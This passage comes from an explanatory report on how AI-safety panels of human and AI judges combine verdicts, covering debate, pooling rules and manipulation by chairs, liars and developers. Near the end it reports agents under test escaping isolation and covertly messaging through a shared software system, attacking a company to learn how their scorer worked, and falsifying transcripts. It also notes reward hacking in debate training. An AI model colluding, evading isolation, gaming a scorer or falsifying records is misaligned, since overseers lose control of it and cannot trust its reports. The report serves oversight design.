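| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
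| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

Across all judgments, discussion did not raise agreement with outsiders. Agreement rose only among judgments that researchers made with strong confidence, and there were just 76 such comparisons before discussion and 65 after. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. These were easy to settle by talking. Others came from different expectations about how well a technique would work or different views of what makes research valuable, which an hour's conversation is less likely to resolve.

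*TASTE* measures agreement with researchers, who may themselves be wrong about which research is best. It also tests how well judges assess research proposals rather than dangerous models, and a judge could be good at one and poor at the other. But a safety panel often has to make similar judgments without known correct answers, and its organizer should test candidate judges on comparable cases before giving them a vote.

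Such a test needs many cases. With 92 pairs, the uncertainty for each model is about ten points in either direction, so a model that scores 50% could have a true accuracy of 40% or 60%. A vote among several such models would make the panel more accurate if the true figure were 60%, and less accurate if it were 40%.

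## Judges who watch AI systems debate

The models in *TASTE* judged proposals that human experts could also assess, but a panel overseeing a very capable AI system may face answers that none of its members could have produced or can fully check. Researchers call supervising AI on such tasks scalable oversight. One method they have proposed is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable model, alone decides which is right.

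Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If they are right, a judge who could never have found the flaw in an answer may still recognize it once the opposing debater points it out. They also proved that perfect debaters allow a judge with limited computing time to settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes (summarized in *The Oversight Game*, 2025). Working out who wins a long board game is often such a problem. A judge working alone might have to examine billions of lines of play, but if each debater always gives the best reply to the other's last move, the judge has to check only one.

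### What the experiments have found

Experiments with real, imperfect debaters have given mixed results. In several early ones, the debaters could read a long passage that the judge could not see. Akbir Khan and colleagues used this design in 2024 with language models as debaters. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Judges were more accurate with debate, and making the debaters more persuasive improved accuracy further. In the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to mathematics, programming, logic and images. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks, and judges who had the same information as the debaters were not consistently more accurate with debate than when they answered alone.

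Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suggest in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that some of the early gains came from debaters quoting the hidden passage, which the judge could have used without any debate. Consultancy is also easy to beat if the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges in human consultancies made many of their errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

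Elasky and colleagues had one model solve a problem and defend its solution, while a critic could agree or disagree. The judge, a weaker model, could see the whole problem. The researchers tested five pairings of debater and judge on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In three pairings, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights recognizing right and wrong solutions equally. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

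The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections. In the two pairings where it didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own after seeing a critique. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that an organizer could easily test for both conditions before relying on debate. Later rounds of rebuttal had no measurable benefit, so one good critique may be enough.

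Debate can also train a model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model when a weaker judge accepted its solutions to mathematics problems. Without a critic, the model learned to win approval for wrong solutions, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic raised its peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, and its accuracy then held up much better as training continued.

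Kenton and colleagues averaged eight separate verdicts from the same model, so the judge in this experiment was a kind of small panel. Averaging can't correct a bias that all eight verdicts share. In early runs, the critic won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge favored, until the researchers limited their length.

### Public evidence without an agreed strength

Every judge on a panel can read the same debate transcript, which makes it public evidence. But the theorems on the order of updating and pooling also require members to agree on the likelihood ratio, and a transcript has no published error rates. Its strength as evidence depends on how likely these debaters were to produce it if the model is dangerous, compared with if it is safe. That depends on their skill and what they chose to leave out.

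Suppose the debater who calls a model dangerous clearly wins the exchange. Reviewer A thinks a good debater would win like this 80% of the time if the model is dangerous and 40% of the time if it is safe, a ratio of 2. Reviewer B agrees on the first figure but thinks the second is 10%, a ratio of 8, and neither reviewer can look up the correct figure.

Judges can draw opposite conclusions from the same debates. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate 100 factual questions about science and technology, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research into them. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Every judge chose an answer before and after reading the transcript. The researchers instructed half of the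 AI judges to hold a true general belief about the topic (supersonic aircraft exist) and the other half to hold a false one (nobody has managed to build them).

| AI judge | Correct with true belief, before and after debate | Correct with false belief, before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% |
| GPT-4o | 90% → 95% | 18% → 27% |
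| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% |

The two groups of GPT-5.2 judges moved further apart. If they had agreed on the strength of the transcripts, they would all have moved in the same direction. They may have diverged partly because they were following instructions, which told them to answer from their assigned perspective and also to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons.

Some judges' verdicts depended on which argument they saw first. Llama 3.1-8B, with no assigned belief, was right 83% of the time when the argument for the correct answer came first and 42% when it came second. Showing a model each debate in both orders, as Baig and colleagues did with research proposals, reduces this effect.

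Aggregate-then-update is therefore hard to use with a debate. A secretary who averaged the judges' credences before the debate would need a likelihood ratio for the transcript to update that average. The secretary could estimate one by running the same debaters on questions with known answers and recording how often the winner was right. But the estimate would hold only for those debaters and similar questions. In most cases the judges will have to read the transcript and revise their own views.

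### Recording, voting and discussing

Members of a panel of debate judges can record a credence before they read the transcript, vote alone after reading it, or discuss it and then vote. No experiment has compared all three. According to Carro and colleagues, earlier debate experiments used a single judge for each debate. Their own study comes closest, but it can't show the effect of answering before reading because all their judges did so. They also formed their panels afterwards, by grouping people who had read the same debate in other parts of the study into threes and working out how each group would have voted.

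| Human judges | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 individuals | 41% | 58% | – |
| 72 groups of three, by majority vote | 43% | 63% | – |
| 127 individuals in discussion groups | 52% | 63% | 62% |
| 105 individuals who discussed with two AI models | 50% | 54% | 57% |

Debate helped people considerably. Consultancy didn't, although it raised their confidence more than debate did.

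Carro and colleagues conclude that voting produced the largest gain of the group methods, but this reflects a lower starting point, because the voting groups finished at 62.5% accuracy and the people in discussion groups at 62.2%. The comparison is also between group majorities and individuals. Across the three debate experiments that supplied the voting groups, individuals were right about 59% of the time after reading. Three independent judges with that accuracy would have a correct majority 63% of the time, close to the voting groups' result. With only 72 voting groups, their true accuracy could be ten points higher or lower.

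The evidence against discussion is a little better, because the same people answered before and after it. Their accuracy didn't change, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. A panel that discusses a debate may therefore report its verdict with more confidence without being any more accurate.

The judges' first answers are useful. In the three debate experiments, 83 people changed their answer after reading the transcript, and 58 of them (70%) changed to the right one. The 241 who kept their answer were right only 55% of the time. A secretary with only the final votes couldn't have told the two groups apart. A change of mind can also be a bad sign. Claude Sonnet 4 with no assigned belief started at 85% accuracy, and only 5 of its 22 changes were to the right answer. A panel would have to learn from past cases how much weight to give judges who changed their answers.

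Confidence was also a useful signal for people. Those who rated their confidence at least 75 out of 100 after reading a debate were right 74% of the time. Weighting votes by confidence raised the human groups' accuracy to 65%, a difference of only two groups out of 72. Confidence was misleading among AI judges with a false belief, because they were more confident in answers that fitted the belief.

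Carro and colleagues tested voting and discussion separately, using AI judges on the same debates. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were right 54% of the time when they voted and 44% of the time when they had to reach a consensus. Individual copies were right 50% of the time after an open discussion. Only the consensus result differs clearly from the vote, partly because the 4% of panels that couldn't agree were scored as wrong.

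Discussion worked better in panels of different models than in panels of copies of one model. In panels of seven, discussion raised individual accuracy from 58% to 64% when the models were mixed, but lowered it from 51% to 48% when they were copies. Copies in the minority gave up their answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In mixed panels, judges in the minority gave up their answer more often when they were wrong. But Carro and colleagues didn't test voting by mixed panels, so a simple vote might have done at least as well as discussion.

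### Judges who expect the AI to be right

Judges of a debate don't normally know which side the AI system would take if it could choose. In practice, however, people often see an AI system's answer before they check it, and they may have good reason to expect it to be right. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) examined how well people supervise AI under these conditions.

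Recchia and colleagues first reanalyzed a well-known 2022 study, in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could chat with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. On questions of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer, compared with 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one, and they did best when they asked the model nothing. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people gave their own answer if they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

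That strategy can score higher than either partner alone, even if no one checks the model's answers. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30% of a set of two-option questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 65%. A model gets 80% right on every kind of question. If the person defers to the model whenever they don't know, the pair scores 86%, but the person accepts all the model's mistakes on unfamiliar questions. The reanalysis doesn't prove that people did this, since harder questions might also lead to longer conversations.

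Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people each answered four difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who chatted with it were right 69% of the time, and those who also read its arguments for both answers, a one-turn debate, were right 73%, about as often as the model alone.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each received 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they gave an initial probability and then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They gave a second probability, spent about 20 minutes on online research, and gave a third. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

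The list didn't help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, and those without it were right 74% of the time. Accepting every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%.

The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer on average, even when that answer was wrong. Many took their failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

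Even a careful judge will sometimes become more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose a judge gives the AI's answer a credence of 0.75, and research would turn up a contradiction 30% of the time if the answer is wrong and 5% of the time if it is right. Finding no contradiction multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.70, or about 1.4, which raises the credence to 0.80. Finding one lowers it to 0.33. Since research turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers, the judge's average credence in wrong answers should fall from 0.75 to about 0.66. The people in the experiment became more confident in wrong answers on average, so they must have overrated the evidence from their searches.

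The judges had all written down a credence before they saw GPT-4's answer, so this step evidently does not prevent confirmation bias. It is useful to a panel because it gives the secretary a set of judgments that the AI has not influenced.

The experiments used simple methods and people who were not experts in the subjects, and Recchia and colleagues say other methods may do better. They knew of no public test with human judges in which an oversight method had beaten a leading model that argued for its own best answer.

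### Showing raters the AI's work or keeping them apart

A panel that includes both people and an AI rater can collect their ratings separately and then combine them, or it can show people the AI's work before they rate. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried both methods on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Raters had to classify each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The AI rater searched the web and rated each sentence up to 50 times. Its verdict was its most common rating, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave that rating.

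| Method | Correct on all sentences |
|---|---|
| Individual people, unassisted | 75.1% |
| Majority of people, unassisted | 80.6% |
| AI rater alone | 87.7% |
| AI rater, with unassisted people deciding the doubtful cases | 89.3% |
| AI rater, with people who saw its evidence deciding the doubtful cases | 91.3% |

The combining rule used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and the human raters' majority verdict otherwise, with no averaging. The human majority decided 280 sentences and was right on 71% of them, while the AI was right on 61%. On the other 1,638, the AI was right about 92% of the time. The method worked because the AI was less accurate on sentences where it was less confident, and because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on those sentences.

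On the 280 doubtful sentences, Jain and colleagues also tested nine kinds of assistance. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did much better when the AI was right but significantly worse when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Only one kind of assistance improved overall accuracy: showing raters the AI's search results and quotations without its reasoning or verdict. This raised individual accuracy from 69% to 73% and did not reduce accuracy when the AI was wrong. Raters who saw two opposing write-ups, as in a one-turn debate, did no better than those without help, perhaps because there was so much to read that they ignored the write-ups.

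The best method in the table therefore shows people what the AI found but not what it concluded, then sends each case to whichever rater is likely to be better at it. Chan and Markou gave FDA committees similar advice.

The last two points of accuracy are less certain than the rest. Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences they measured the result on, and people who had practiced in earlier rounds could take part in the round that produced the 91.3%. In a later round, unassisted individuals were right 83% of the time, the AI's evidence no longer helped them, and seeing its reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Combining separate ratings still beat the AI alone, at 90.3%.

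### A model of AI advice before a vote

In *First Steps Towards Human-AI Ranking Aggregation* (2026), Karge, Ferguson and colleagues analyze mathematically what happens when a whole panel receives AI advice just before it votes. They distinguish "AI-first" assistance, where people see the advice from the start, from "AI-follow" assistance, where people form their own view first, and they model the second. Each member privately picks an answer, the AI announces its answer, and each member then adopts the AI's answer with a fixed probability or otherwise keeps their own. The answer with the most votes wins.

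Suppose a panel of 25 reviewers must choose between two verdicts. Each reviewer is right 60% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and all of their judgments are independent.

| How the panel uses the AI's verdict | Each reviewer correct | Panel correct |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 60% | 85% |
| Each reviewer has a 10% chance of copying it | 62% | 87% |
| Each reviewer has a 50% chance of copying it | 70% | 80% |
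| Reviewers vote without seeing it, and the secretary adds it as 3.4 votes | 60% | 89% |

When each of the 25 reviewers has a 50% chance of copying the AI's answer, each reviewer becomes more accurate, but the panel becomes less accurate. The panel almost always reaches the same answer as the AI, even when the AI is wrong, because each reviewer is then right only 30% of the time.

Adding the AI's verdict afterwards works better because all the reviewers' own judgments remain in the count. The verdict is equivalent to about 3.4 votes because its likelihood ratio is 4, a reviewer's vote has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and 1.5 raised to the power 3.4 is about 4.

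Karge and colleagues derive a limit on how much copying a panel can tolerate before their guarantee of accuracy no longer applies. Let d be the difference between an average member's chance of picking the right answer and their chance of picking any particular wrong one. The probability of copying must then stay below

d / (1 + d)

For the 25 reviewers, d is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the limit is one in six.

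In their example, 50 people choose among three possible answers, and d is 0.3. Without AI advice, the right answer wins with a probability of at least 0.79. If an AI that is right only 20% of the time persuades each person with a probability of 0.1, the guarantee falls to 0.16. These are lower bounds, and the panel could do much better. The first version of the formula was also too pessimistic, since even a perfect AI lowered the guarantee. A second paper by the same group, *When AI Influence Helps or Hurts*, corrects this. For the AI that is right 20% of the time, the new formula guarantees about 0.47 if the AI's mistakes are split evenly between the two wrong answers. With an AI that is right 80% of the time and persuades each person with a probability of 0.05, the guarantee rises from 0.79 to 0.83.

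In the model, reviewers are as likely to copy the AI when they are sure of their own answer as when they are guessing. Real reviewers probably copy more when they are unsure, which would make the advice less harmful. But the AI's mistakes in the model are also unrelated to the reviewers' mistakes, whereas in practice a persuasive wrong argument can mislead both.

Keeping the AI's verdict separate also limits the damage if the panel has overrated it. Suppose the AI is right only 60% of the time, but both panels treat its verdict as before. The panel that adds the verdict as 3.4 votes is right 81% of the time, compared with 61% for the panel whose members have a 50% chance of copying it.

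## How each order can be manipulated

The chair of a safety panel, one of its members or the model's developer may want a particular verdict regardless of the evidence. How easily they can get it depends partly on whether the panel updates before or after pooling its members' judgments.

### A chair who chooses the order

Suppose a regulator blocks any model whose probability of danger is above 0.75, and the panel averages its members' credences. In the running case, the panel reaches 0.70 if the reviewers revise first and 0.79 if the secretary averages first. A chair who can choose the order after seeing the test result therefore decides whether the regulator blocks the model, without changing anyone's opinion or hiding any evidence.

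The chair has this power only when the threshold falls between the two figures, which are further apart when the members disagree more. Averaging first makes the panel react more strongly to any result, so a chair who wants to block the model would average first after a positive test and let the reviewers revise first after a negative one. A developer who controls when the report arrives can do the reverse by sending a positive result before the reviewers file their figures and a negative result afterwards.

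Choosing the order is a form of agenda setting. Social choice theory is the study of collective decisions, and one of its lessons, as *Collective agency and positive political theory* describes it, is to ask which majority decides for a group, since that depends on the procedure. In the earlier example of linked yes/no claims, three reviewers blocked a release by 2 to 1 if they revised before voting and allowed it if they voted first, so a chair could have obtained either verdict by choosing the order.

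The panel can remove most of this power by fixing the order before anyone sees the evidence, or all of it by using a pooling rule that gives the same answer in both orders. In the running example, geometric pooling gives 0.75 either way, which is exactly the threshold, so the rules would also have to state whether 0.75 counts as too dangerous.

Aggregate-then-update gives whoever revises the pooled figure another opportunity to manipulate the verdict. The secretary reaches 0.79 by multiplying the panel's odds by 9. If the secretary claimed that the test's false positive rate was 13% instead of 10%, the ratio would fall to 6.9 and the verdict to just under 0.75. A reviewer who did the same when revising separately would change only their own figure. However, the secretary's revision is a single calculation, which anyone can check if the panel publishes the pooled figure and the error rates.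 It is harder to check why a reviewer moved from 0.5 to 0.85 instead of 0.9.

### One false number

Geometric pooling stops the chair from exploiting the order, but it makes the panel more vulnerable to a dishonest member. Suppose five reviewers all believe the probability of danger is 0.8, but one of them wants the regulator to release the model and reports a much lower figure.

| Pooling rule | Fifth reviewer reports 0.8 | Fifth reviewer reports 0.001 | Fifth reviewer reports 0.000001 |
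|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Geometric pooling | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Median | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A lie by one of five reviewers can lower the average by at most 0.16. Geometric pooling has no such limit because it averages the logarithms of the odds, which fall without bound as the reported credence approaches zero. If the panel refused to accept any figure below 0.01, the lie could lower the pooled credence only to 0.55. But then it could matter again whether the panel updates before or after pooling, because a reviewer whose honest credence fell below 0.01 after a negative test would have to report 0.01.

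The order also affects how much influence a lie has after new evidence. Averaging first reduces that influence if the evidence contradicts the lie and increases it if the evidence supports the lie. Suppose the fifth reviewer has reported 0.001 and the test then comes back positive. If the secretary averaged first, the panel ends at 0.94, because updating the average shifts weight away from anyone who thought a positive result unlikely. The liar's share of the weight falls from 20% to 3%. If the reviewers revise first, the panel ends at 0.78. After a negative result, however, averaging first would raise the liar's share to 46%.

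With geometric pooling, the order makes no difference only if every member actually revises their estimate. A dishonest member who has seen the positive test can report 0.001 again. The panel then ends at 0.82, instead of the 0.87 it would reach if the secretary pooled the original figures and then applied the test. Aggregating first makes dishonest members commit to a number before they know what evidence they need to outweigh.

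### Rules that resist an extreme report

For a single yes/no claim, a panel with an odd number of members can make the order irrelevant by taking the median instead of using ordinary geometric pooling. If everyone accepts the same likelihood ratio, the evidence multiplies all the members' odds by the same number, which leaves their ranking unchanged. The member in the middle before the update is still in the middle after it, so the panel gets the same result whether it takes the median before or after updating.

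A trimmed mean works for the same reason. The secretary removes the highest and lowest figures and takes the geometric mean of the remaining odds. Suppose five reviewers report credences of 0.001, 0.5, 0.67, 0.8 and 0.9. The middle three have odds of 1, 2 and 4, and their geometric mean is 2. A positive test then raises the panel's odds ninefold, to 18. If the reviewers revise first, the same three remain in the middle, with odds of 9, 18 and 36, and their geometric mean is also 18. Without trimming, the geometric mean of all five odds would have been about 0.6 before the test.

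With an even number of members, the secretary has to combine the two middle figures, usually by averaging them. For a panel of two, this is the ordinary average, so the gap between 0.70 and 0.79 returns. Taking the geometric mean of the two middle members' odds avoids the gap.

These results don't contradict the theorems that single out geometric pooling, because Dietrich assumes more than two worlds. With three worlds, evidence can change the members' ranking. Suppose three reviewers give these credences:

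| | Harmless | Cyber danger | Biological danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Reviewer 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Reviewer 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Median | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The reviewers then learn for certain that the model poses no biological danger. If the panel has already taken the medians, its credence in "harmless" becomes 0.3 / 0.6, or 0.50. If the reviewers revise first, their credences in "harmless" become 0.67, 0.75 and 0.17, with a median of 0.67. Reviewer 2's credence is now higher than Reviewer 1's because Reviewer 2 had put most of their credence on biological danger, which the news ruled out.

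A panel that wants this protection therefore has to ask one yes/no question and agree on the strength of the evidence. It also loses information when the outlier is honest. If the reviewer who says 0.001 has discovered that the laboratory tested the wrong model, the median discards that discovery. The trimmed mean, which removes one figure from each end, also protects the panel against only one liar. If three reviewers say 0.8 and two say 0.001, the trimmed mean is 0.20, while the median is still 0.8.

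### Strategic reports

Dietrich and List define manipulation as misreporting a judgment to move the group's answer towards what one really thinks. If a committee averages its judgments, a reviewer who believes 0.3 and expects the average to be 0.6 can lower it by reporting 0.1. Misreporting doesn't help this reviewer if the committee uses the median instead. Suppose the credences are 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The lowest reviewer can report 0.001 and the median will stay at 0.6, while a report above 0.6 would raise the median, away from the reviewer's own view. Dietrich and List give the example of Francis Galton's study of about 800 visitors to an English fair who guessed the weight of an ox. None of the visitors could have brought the median closer to their own estimate by reporting a different one.

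The definition covers only members who want the panel to agree with them, not someone who believes one thing and wants the panel to conclude another. If the reviewer who believes 0.8 reports 0.001, the median in the example falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The lie changes the median because it moves the reviewer's figure from above the median to below it, but it can move the median only as far as the next reviewer's figure.

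The protection disappears when a panel judges several connected questions. Dietrich and List prove that when three or more issues constrain one another, no rule can prevent manipulation while accepting every consistent set of judgments, returning consistent verdicts, treating all members alike and being neutral between any two opinions that divide the group. A panel can vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from them, as the earlier court could. Misreporting then can't help a member get the verdict they want on a premise, but it can still help a member who cares only about the conclusion.

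With probabilities, too, the limits on preventing manipulation begin when a group judges more than one claim. *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2023) shows that a group that assigns probabilities to more than one claim and its negation can't prevent manipulation unless it lets one member decide everything or sometimes rejects an opinion that all its members share. To prevent manipulation, the group must combine its members' probabilities for each claim separately. If it must also accept unanimous opinions, then by Wagner's theorem it can use only weighted averages, and any member who has some but not all of the weight can manipulate those by exaggerating.

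These theorems identify opportunities to manipulate, but members won't always take them. Dietrich and List note that whether they do depends on how much they know about one another's judgments and whether they care about being truthful. Panels that circulate everyone's figures before a final round give a dishonest member the information needed to work out which false figure would produce the result they want.

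### Members who argue for their side

A member can also mislead the others during discussion. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005), in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, analyze a three-person jury whose members all want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Each juror has seen one private clue, which may be misleading. Cautious jurors would convict only if all three clues point to guilt, while eager jurors would convict if at least one does. The jurors report their clues in a straw poll before voting.

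A juror who is eager to convict has reason to lie when her own clue points to innocence and conviction requires a unanimous vote. Her report can change the verdict only when both the other clues point to guilt and a cautious colleague needs a third to convict. She wants a conviction in that case, so she claims that her clue points to guilt too. Lying is safe because, if the poll shows that nobody else has evidence of guilt, she can still block the conviction alone by voting to acquit. On a panel that needed unanimity to block an AI model, any member who favored blocking on slight evidence would have the same incentive.

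Under majority rule, the same lie is risky. If both of her colleagues are eager and have clues that point to innocence, her false report will lead them to convict, and she can't stop them. If she doesn't know how cautious they are, this risk can keep her honest. If each clue is right 80% of the time, Austen-Smith and Feddersen's formula and its mirror image for cautious jurors imply that everyone does best by telling the truth when each colleague's chance of being cautious is between about 36% and 64%.

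Austen-Smith and Feddersen conclude that making members declare their biases before a discussion makes full sharing of information less likely, because members who know one another's leanings can predict when a lie will succeed. This is a concern for panels that require declarations of interests. But they assume that nobody can check what a member claims to have seen. If members can support their claims with verifiable evidence, the comparison of voting rules reverses, and unanimity encourages sharing the most. A panel of reviewers who test AI models can often meet that condition by asking for logs.

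People lie much less than such models predict. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) had groups decide by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity, in some cases with members whose interests conflicted. The voting rules led to significantly different outcomes when members couldn't talk first, but discussion shrank those differences considerably and improved decisions under every rule. Participants mostly told the truth about their clues, then voted for the option that most of the reported clues supported.

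Those participants could chat freely and did not know one another's biases, both of which may encourage honesty. *Communication and voting in heterogeneous committees* (Le Quement and Marcin, 2017) reports an experiment without either feature. Students in Bonn formed committees of three that had to guess whether a hidden jar was mostly red or mostly blue. Each student saw one ball, which matched the jar's main color 70% of the time, and announced a color before the vote. A correct decision paid a member four times as much if the jar was mostly that member's favored color, and everyone knew who favored which. Even so, 82% of the students consistently told the truth, while the other 18% consistently lied when their ball was not their favored color.

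Even if only 18% of potential members would lie, 45% of randomly chosen panels of three would contain at least one liar, as would 63% of panels of five. The students also earned only about ten euros each for 20 rounds, far less than a developer might gain from a favorable verdict. The problem may be worse in larger groups. Odora, in *Deliberation and Voting*, proves that when voters' interests partly conflict and the electorate is large enough, honest communication is not an equilibrium under any voting rule, meaning that someone would always gain by deviating from it.

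The median offers much less protection against a dishonest reviewer who persuades colleagues, because the lie then changes several estimates instead of one. Suppose five reviewers all believe 0.8. If one reports 0.001 and talks two others down to 0.2, the median falls to 0.2. If the reviewers had written private estimates before the discussion, the secretary could at least see that two of them had changed their minds.

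### A persuasive wrong member among AI models

In panels of language models, a persuasive member who is wrong may be hard to detect because discussion quickly removes disagreement. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) found that one round of debate removed nearly all disagreement, and by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. A ballot that checked the answers corrected some errors when held before the debate, but had no effect when held afterwards. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared debates among three agents with a majority vote on their first answers. Debate raised accuracy by about one percentage point for two families of models, with no clear gain for a third, but it consistently made the agents more likely to agree on the same wrong answer.

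One wrong model does not easily overturn a panel that is mostly right. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that started in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time. Agents facing a wrong majority did much worse, by an amount that depended on the model. A misleading member is therefore most dangerous on hard questions, where many of the others are already wrong and it can give them a reason to keep their answers.

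Good and bad arguments both spread when models read each other's reasoning. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) compared models that read their peers' full reasoning with models that only reconsidered their own. On questions where the models disagreed, reading peers' reasoning raised individual accuracy from 42% to 46%. Across all 4,900 questions, however, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time under both conditions. These experiments mainly measure how mistakes spread, so they are only indirect evidence of how well a model could deliberately mislead the others. They still give an organizer good reason to run any check on the models' first answers, before they read each other's reasoning.

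### Whoever selects the evidence

A panel of honest reviewers can still reach the wrong verdict if someone else chooses what they read. Suppose a developer runs ten independent tests on a model, with the error rates from the running case, and sends the panel only one of the results, a negative one. Five reviewers who all start at even odds take it at face value and divide their odds by 9. Each now gives a probability of 0.10, and every pooling rule that respects unanimity returns 0.10 too. If only one reviewer had read the result, the average would have been 0.42 and the median 0.5. Sharing the selected result gives it full weight in every reviewer's judgment, and the secretary sees five reviewers who agree.

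Pooling first doesn't protect the panel, because the secretary combines the original figures into a credence of 0.5, divides the odds by 9 and also gets 0.10. A panel could avoid being swayed by the selected report only by refusing to update, but then it would ignore honest reports too.

The reviewers use the wrong likelihood ratio. They should base it on the probability that the developer would have had a negative result to send. A dangerous model gives a negative result on any one test 10% of the time, but it gives at least one negative result in ten tests 65% of the time. A safe model nearly always gives at least one. A negative result from a developer who may have picked the best of ten should therefore multiply the odds that the model is dangerous by about 0.65 instead of 0.11, which lowers a reviewer's probability of danger from 0.50 to 0.39. The panel can avoid guessing the number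 of tests by requiring developers to register each one before running it and to report every result.

Opposing debaters have a reason to point out missing results, but can do so only if they have seen them. Panel members can also be selective. On the EU's scientific panel, the three members with access to a company's confidential documents would choose what to tell the other 57.

### Checking that evaluators are independent

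The median's resistance to lies depends on most members reporting their own judgments, and its accuracy depends on members judging independently. Dietrich and List prove that the median becomes more accurate as a group grows if members are independent and each has a better than even chance of not overestimating and a better than even chance of not underestimating. They call the independence assumption unrealistic because members talk and rely on shared evidence. In *How groups make good decisions* (2026), LMU's article about the study, List says the findings also matter for AI systems in which several agents combine information.

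Running each AI evaluator in its own isolated environment does not guarantee independence, because the isolation can fail on a large scale. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks and meant to keep them fully apart. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. They had noticed traces of one another in a shared system for installing software and turned it into a message board. About 700 went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face, mainly to learn how OpenAI's automated scorer worked. Redwood Research, which had a staff member on the investigation, adds that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

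These agents were taking a test, and many of them shared a motive: they wanted to pass even though their tasks were impossible. A panel of evaluators might have no such motive, but if its members did communicate, the secretary's calculations would be badly wrong. Suppose seven AI evaluators are each right 70% of the time, and all seven call a model safe. If they judged independently and the panel started at even odds, the odds that they are right are about 377 to 1. If six of them copied the seventh, the odds are only 7 to 3.

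Reading the evaluators' own records may not reveal the problem. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although only on a small scale. The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents".

An organizer can look for communication between evaluators without relying on the transcripts by giving them cases with known answers, first all at the same time and then one by one on separate systems that share no storage. Models with similar training will make some of the same mistakes in both runs. If they are wrong on the same cases noticeably more often when they run at the same time, they may be in contact, and the secretary shouldn't count their verdicts as separate votes.
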